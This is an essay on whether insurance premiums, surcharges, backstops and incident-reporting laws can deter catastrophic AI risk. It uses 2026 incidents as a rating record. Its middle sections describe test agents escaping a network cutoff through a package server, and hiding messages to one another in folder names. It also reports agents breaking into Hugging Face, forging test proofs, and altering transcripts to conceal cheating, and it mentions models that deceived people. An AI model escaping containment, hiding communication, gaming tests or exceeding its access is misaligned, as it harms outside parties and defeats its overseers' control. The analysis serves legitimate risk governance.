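An extra percentage point of disaster risk raises the return by 1.1 percentage points, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk raises it by only 0.02 percentage points. If people feared extinction enough to save less, interest rates might rise, but they would rise for safe borrowers too.

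The bonds could still help indirectly if the disasters they cover share causes with extinction. One trigger that Reti and Weil consider is an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set amount. With that trigger, investors would want a higher return from developers whose systems were more likely to escape control.

The choice of trigger also affects how much a developer gains from being careful. Reti and Weil note that if the bonds pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set level, one developer's carelessness can also cost investors in its rivals' bonds money, which weakens the incentive to be careful. They also say that weak demand for the bonds would be a useful warning of danger. It could be, but strong demand would be almost no evidence about the danger of extinction.

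### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for using them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers mostly failed to do this and would probably fail with AI too.

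Companies often kept attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also relied on questionnaires that could miss important details. For example, a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

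Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company might spend $200,000 on security that saved its insurer $300,000 in expected claims and still pay the same premium. An insurer that investigated more thoroughly might lose customers to one that asked fewer questions.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) also found, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, that insurers sometimes reduced liability without reducing risk. After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by insurers may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, because victims could use the record in court. This makes it harder for the company and the insurer to learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers can price some AI risks, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but favour compulsory reporting for risks that are harder to observe.

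In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic security requirements. He adds that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, which they could not do with nuclear reactors. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if policymakers accepted his argument, though he did the research before he joined.

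He also argues that crude premiums do some good. A premium based on revenue or the scale of deployment rises as a developer does more, so it can slow the whole industry, which matters if the activity is dangerous even with the best known precautions. But such a premium gives a developer no reason to choose the safer of two ways to earn the same revenue.

Trout's evidence that insurers can price catastrophes is less convincing. He says that by the 1970s nuclear insurers had estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The comparison depends on what counts as serious. If only meltdowns count, the worldwide rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was about ten times too high and the government's about five times too low.

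Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are also optimistic, and point out that cyber insurance has grown into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That growth shows that insurers can sell cover for a new and poorly understood risk, but not that their customers became safer, which was Schwarcz and Wolff's concern.

### Insurance mandates and public backstops

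Weil's July 2026 proposal gives insurers a larger role than his earlier work did. It would make liability insurance compulsory, as an alternative to letting developers hire licensed private organisations to certify their safety. Because insurers have little at stake in catastrophes that would cost more than they could pay, Weil would make them disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also add public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

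Trout would prefer the developers to own a mutual insurer together, as nuclear operators do. Trout also recommends an insurance mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and bars developers from meeting it through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Such subsidiaries would bring in no outside money or independent judgment.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes shared residual liability, which would make the leading AI developers jointly responsible for losses that the one at fault could not pay. It is an AI version of the nuclear industry's retrospective premium. If five developers could each pay $100 billion, sharing would raise the largest loss they could cover from $100 billion to $500 billion, which is still only half the loss in Weil's example.

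CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It reports that OpenAI's cover is limited to roughly $300 million. It mainly worries that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it, so deterrence is a secondary aim. A backstop without a risk-based fee could make developers less careful. Weil rejects the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act as a model for a similar reason. The Act limits what operators owe, and he wants AI developers to bear the risk of a catastrophe.

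Under the government's backstop for terrorism insurance, most charges come after an attack. The Treasury must recover much or all of what it spends through surcharges on later premiums, but only if total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law. The largest attacks may therefore lead to no compulsory surcharge.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would copy a different part of that programme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroyed data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hit a large cloud provider. Taking part has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017, and the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

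A similar exercise for AI could help an agency estimate the cost of the disasters in Trout's survey. The agency could not use it to estimate how likely they are, because insurers assume the attack happens and estimate its cost. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be far larger than the attacks in these exercises. For extinction, insurers would have no claims to estimate, so the agency would have to choose the price itself.

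## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a rating record

Underwriters could now begin to rate AI developers on their own records, because several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Weil cites as evidence that ordinary precautions also reduce the worst risks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, but they got out through an internal server called Artifactory, which they could still use to fetch software packages.

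According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through Artifactory because it could not open some linked files it needed. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had got online. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

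By the next day agents had a new message board, this time hidden in the names of folders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. They soon worked out how to forge the hidden string, but wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject the forgery. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

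The agents used passwords and keys that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It found its connection to the break-in on 20 July, after another alarm. OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

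### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. In June an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government received the report on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

The list of incidents kept growing in the autumn. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) mentions models that deceived people, created fake identities and broke into government websites during testing. The Hindustan Times also reports on an agent that submitted false tips about unsolved murders.

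These events differ a lot in severity. Nobody has reported a death from any of them, and an insurer that looked only at claims might find little to charge for. But the break-ins count as incidents under the definitions used here for experience rating, even if they cost the victims nothing, because the agents gained unauthorized access.

### What counts as one event

Suppose an insurer charges a developer $500 million a year and raises the premium by 50% for three years after each event. One event then costs the developer an extra $250 million a year, or $750 million in all. OpenAI's extra premium for the summer's incidents would depend heavily on how the insurer counted events.

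| What the insurer counts | Events | Total surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode, May to July | 1 | $750 million |
| The break-in, plus each earlier time staff saw unauthorized activity (late May, 27 June, 5 July) | 4 | $3 billion |
| Each agent that joined the attack | about 700 | about $525 billion |

Counting each agent separately would be absurd, since the 700 worked together. Counting the whole episode once is also flawed, because further intrusions would cost the developer nothing extra and the plan would give it no reason to stop the agents after the first. Property reinsurers have the same problem with storms, and often treat all the damage within 72 hours as one event. That rule would probably make the main attack of 11–13 July a single event but leave the intrusions of May and June as separate ones.

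The second row is the most useful of the three, because it charges for decisions that a surcharge could change. Stopping the test on 27 June would have left OpenAI with an unfinished run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. But this rule also penalizes developers for noticing incidents. If the internal team had not been looking in May, that row would have three events instead of four. To avoid this, the insurer would have to charge for what competent monitoring should have caught, which is much easier to dispute.

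Developers would certainly argue over which incidents count as separate. OpenAI says it has no evidence that its agents' use of stolen Hugging Face accounts in May was connected to the July attack. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and a firm named Irregular as separate. A developer now loses nothing by calling two events separate, but if each one cost it $750 million, it would try to show that they had the same cause.

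Someone independent would therefore have to establish the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants such an inquiry to cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and so excluded the first intrusions in May. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, a tiny fraction of a $750 million surcharge, so an insurer could easily pay for a more thorough inquiry.

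### Incidents per what?

An insurer also needs to know how much activity produced the incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 30,000, about 2.3% joined the attack. In the UK institute's tests, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 8.2%, but with only 122 runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%. An insurer would also want to know how many tests produced Anthropic's three break-ins.

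The insurer can't conclude from these figures that one developer's agents are safer than another's. The tests gave agents different tasks and chances to misbehave. OpenAI's agents also influenced each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n agents form one group, and the correlation between any two agents' behaviour is ρ, they provide as much information as

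n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 30,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, that comes to about 100. So a test with 30,000 agents that can find each other may tell an insurer less than the UK institute's 122 runs, if those were independent.

The choice of denominator also affects what a developer gains from being careful. If the premium depends on incidents per task, a developer with five incidents in a million tasks can halve its rate by having its agents complete another million trivial spreadsheet tasks. If it depends on incidents per year, big developers pay more than small ones that are equally careful. That would be unfair in ordinary insurance, but it is probably right for an extinction-scale loss, because the public's risk depends on the number of dangerous incidents, regardless of how many harmless tasks the agents also complete. The formula in the first section therefore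 uses the yearly number. Rates per task are still useful for comparing how careful developers are.

### Whether a record outlasts the model

OpenAI used two models in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. If each model had its own rating record, the prototype's would have ended that day, and OpenAI's next model would have started with a clean one.

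The events of 19 July suggest that this would be a mistake. A different internal model, with different final training, found a signing key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also repeated one of the prototype's main attacks on Hugging Face. Changing the model did not remove the weaknesses, which were in OpenAI's systems.

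The prototype's training also mattered. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. An insurer could therefore keep one record of the company's containment and response to alarms, and another of the model's conduct. The first would stay with the company, as an employer's record does when it changes insurers, while the second would count for less with each new model.

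The second record would quickly lose its predictive value. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every four months, and the insurer believes 70% of what it knows about each model applies to the next. After three years and nine replacements, an incident would have 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of its original weight. By then, a three-year surcharge based on the old model's conduct would have almost no predictive value, though it could still act as a deterrent.

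Some insurers already tie cover to a specific model. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This makes sense for an insurer worried about untested models, but it means a developer can escape its record by releasing a new one. The insurer may also struggle to keep up with new releases. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

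### The insurance developers have

A $500 million premium is hypothetical and large. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had found about $300 million in total cover for emerging AI risks. If that cover cost 5% of its limit, the premium would be $15 million a year, and a 50% increase for three years would add a total of $22.5 million.

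George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Brokers said that the companies have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Those policies may cover less in future. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law.

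On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. National Law Review quotes its warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic also tells investors that its existing insurance may not cover all the liability it could face from its models' behaviour or from people who misuse them. Companies have a legal motive to list every possible risk in these filings, so the warning isn't an independent estimate, but it agrees with what Lewin-Smith and the brokers say.

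Both companies have considered doing without insurers. OpenAI thought about setting aside some of its investors' money to pay for lawsuits, and Anthropic used its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. A developer that insures itself pays no premium for an insurer to raise, so experience rating on the scale of the imaginary plan would need a law making cover compulsory or a charge by the state.

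### What $750 million would pay for

Under the nuclear precursor method, the right charge for an event is the probability that it leads to a catastrophe multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. A charge of $750 million is right for a $10 trillion catastrophe if the probability is about 1 in 13,000. If the catastrophe is extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion as in the first section, the probability would have to be about 1 in 107 million.

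| Probability that the event leads to catastrophe | Right charge at $10 trillion | Right charge at $80 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 107 million | about $94,000 | $750 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 13,000 | about $750 million | about $6 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $80 trillion |

Nobody knows which row the Hugging Face break-in belongs in. There are good reasons to put it near the top. The agents were pursuing a passing score, not control of anything outside the test, many stopped when their runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI was able to shut down the models. But they also got past several barriers, divided the work among hundreds of agents, and went from a single foothold to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called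 the break-in "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

People's general views about AI risk provide a rough check. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. If the odds are 10%, and extinction would have to begin with an event like this one, the average probability that such an event leads to extinction is 10% divided by the number of such events that will ever happen. For $750 million to be enough at a valuation of $10 trillion, there would have to be at least 1,333 such events. At $80 quadrillion, there would have to be more than ten million. Someone who thinks the odds of extinction are one in a million would consider $750 million more than enough at the lower valuation, even if there were only one such event.

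An insurer also can't tell from the probability alone which repairs are worth paying for. OpenAI could have prevented much of the July activity by removing the impossible tasks from the test, which led many agents to start cheating. This would have been cheap but would have done little to stop a model that had another reason to escape. Barriers that don't all depend on one package server would have helped in both cases. An insurer that charged only for the break-in would reward both repairs equally, while one that recalculated the probability for each later event would reward the better barriers more.

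The surcharge is small for a company like Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. The extra $250 million a year is less than a day and a half of revenue, and the full $750 million is about four days. At the end of June the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

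The surcharge would have mattered more a year earlier. An extra $250 million is more than 5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but only about 0.4% of a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter. A surcharge fixed in dollars would lose most of its effect before the three years were up. A surcharge set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company, but companies with different revenues would then pay different amounts for the same danger.

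### Retentions, backstops and premiums

After a bad year, an insurer can also raise a customer's retention, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Suppose it raises a developer's retention from $100 million to $1 billion, and the developer has a 5% chance each year of a loss above $1 billion. The change costs the developer an expected $45 million a year. Halving the chance of such a loss would save it $22.5 million a year, but it would save nothing by halving the chance of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect payment.

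The same is true of worse terms on a government backstop. If the government cut its share of losses above $10 billion from 90% to 50%, a developer that caused a $50 billion disaster would owe another $16 billion. That is a strong reason to avoid such a disaster, but it adds nothing to what the developer would pay after an extinction-scale loss. Retentions and backstop terms can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only if the care that prevents collectable losses also prevents extinction.

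A developer pays its premium before any loss occurs, so the premium can include a charge for extinction. If a regulator estimates a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and values the loss at $10 trillion, it can add $1 billion to this year's bill. If the developer convinces the regulator that it has halved the probability, it saves $500 million. The government can include the same kind of charge in a fee for the backstop if it collects the fee in advance. But the regulator has to rely on its own estimate of the risk, while a retention needs no estimate because the developer pays when a loss occurs.

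A liability shield, which would protect developers from some lawsuits, would weaken retentions further. Mondaq reports that opponents of such a shield in government and industry think developers manage risk because they are exposed to liability. That argument concerns losses that could be recovered in court. If a shield removed developers' liability for those losses, a higher retention would apply to very little, but a regulator could keep the premium it sets the same.

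### A bill that arrives after the race

Anthropic's main business plan, as thezvi reads its filing, is to have its models build better models, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that expects its models to do this soon may not care much about a premium three years away. It might expect to be so far ahead by then that $250 million is trivial, or so far behind that it no longer needs the insurance.

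The table shows what the $750 million is worth to such a company if it pays the first instalment a year after the event. The calculation ignores interest.

| Yearly chance of an advance that makes later bills irrelevant | Expected cost of the surcharge |
|---|---|
| 0% | $750 million |
| 10% | $610 million |
| 30% | $383 million |
| 50% | $219 million |
| 80% | $62 million |

The insurer could avoid this problem by collecting the whole surcharge at once, but the company would still compare it with what it gains by moving faster. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. If skipping a precaution raised the company's expected value by 0.04%, it would gain $800 million, which is more than the full surcharge.

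A company in a race values time more than money, so a forced delay might work better than a fine. OpenAI lost the use of its prototype after the break-in, and in September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. If a release would add 10% to the revenue of a company selling at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a month's delay would cost the company $560 million in sales, and it would also lose ground to its rivals. A regulator could require a pause of fixed length after a serious incident, much as Quebec suspends the licences of drivers with too many points. The pause would matter more to a company that expects the race to end soon.

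### The price of keeping quiet

A charge of $750 million gives a developer a reason to hide the event. Under the aviation section's formula, the penalty for hiding it must exceed s(1 − q)/q, where s is the surcharge and q is the chance that the insurer finds out anyway. If q is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $3 billion. That is about 16 days of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could pay it. With no penalty, the insurer could charge only about $150 million for a reported event before hiding became the better choice.

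The summer's events suggest that q varies widely between kinds of event. Hugging Face found the July break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so q was close to 1. But outsiders could not see what the agents had done inside Artifactory in May and June, and learned of it from OpenAI in August. A surcharge for those earlier events would have given OpenAI a strong reason to leave them out of its report.

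No surcharge was at stake, but Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could say if they thought an important omission had gone unexplained. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the law should require such investigations above a set level of severity. An insurer would need that requirement too, because a developer would be unlikely to volunteer for an investigation that could cost it $750 million.

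Checking a developer's logs would raise q, but agents may tamper with them. The agents at OpenAI wanted to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer they imagined, and found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. An insurer would do better to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not reach, such as the network's logs.

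### Reporting laws

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. The table's last column shows how likely discovery would have to be for each law's maximum penalty to outweigh a $750 million surcharge.

| Law | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 99.9% |
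| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 99.9%, then 99.6% |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 84% for Anthropic, using its 2025 revenue |

The American penalties are far too small to support a surcharge of this size. The European penalty grows with the company's revenue, but lags by a year. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. On the $35 billion of revenue that thezvi gives for the twelve months to September 2026, the penalty would be about $1.05 billion, and a 42% chance of discovery would be enough to support the surcharge. A company with public shareholders that hides an incident also risks lawsuits from them, which could cost far more than $1 million.

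The laws may not cover the events insurers most want to know about. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it. The European duty applies mainly to models on the market, but an internal prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, the day after it found the connection, so the deadlines made little difference there. They would matter more for an event like the Medicare access, if the developer knew about it long before September.

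An insurer would also need to see the reports. California keeps them out of public records and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, similar to how NASA handles pilots' reports, so insurers could not match incidents to developers. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's system. That could help insurers learn which kinds of event lead to losses, but they would need a separate source that names developers to raise the responsible developer's premium.

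### Directors' cover

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested how insurance could put personal pressure on executives. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when somebody sues a company's leaders over their decisions. Several large AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls. Sacks wrote that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover because of a safety issue reported internally under that agreement.

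Personal liability might get an executive's attention when $750 million of the company's money would not. Suppose an engineer reports that agents have administrator control of an internal server, and the head of research does nothing. If the agents then damage another company and that company's owners sue him, he might have to pay for his own defence and any damages. A $20 million judgment could ruin him but would barely affect his employer, so he would have a good reason to read the report carefully and act on it.

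He would also have reason to make sure the engineer never wrote it. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers' lawyers already discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, and Sacks's suggestion could discourage safety reports too. An insurer could reduce this problem by keeping the cover in force for any issue the company recorded and promptly repaired, and denying it only when leaders had ignored or suppressed a report. Even then, the threat of losing cover works only through lawsuits, so, like a retention, it adds nothing to what an executive would lose in an extinction-scale catastrophe.
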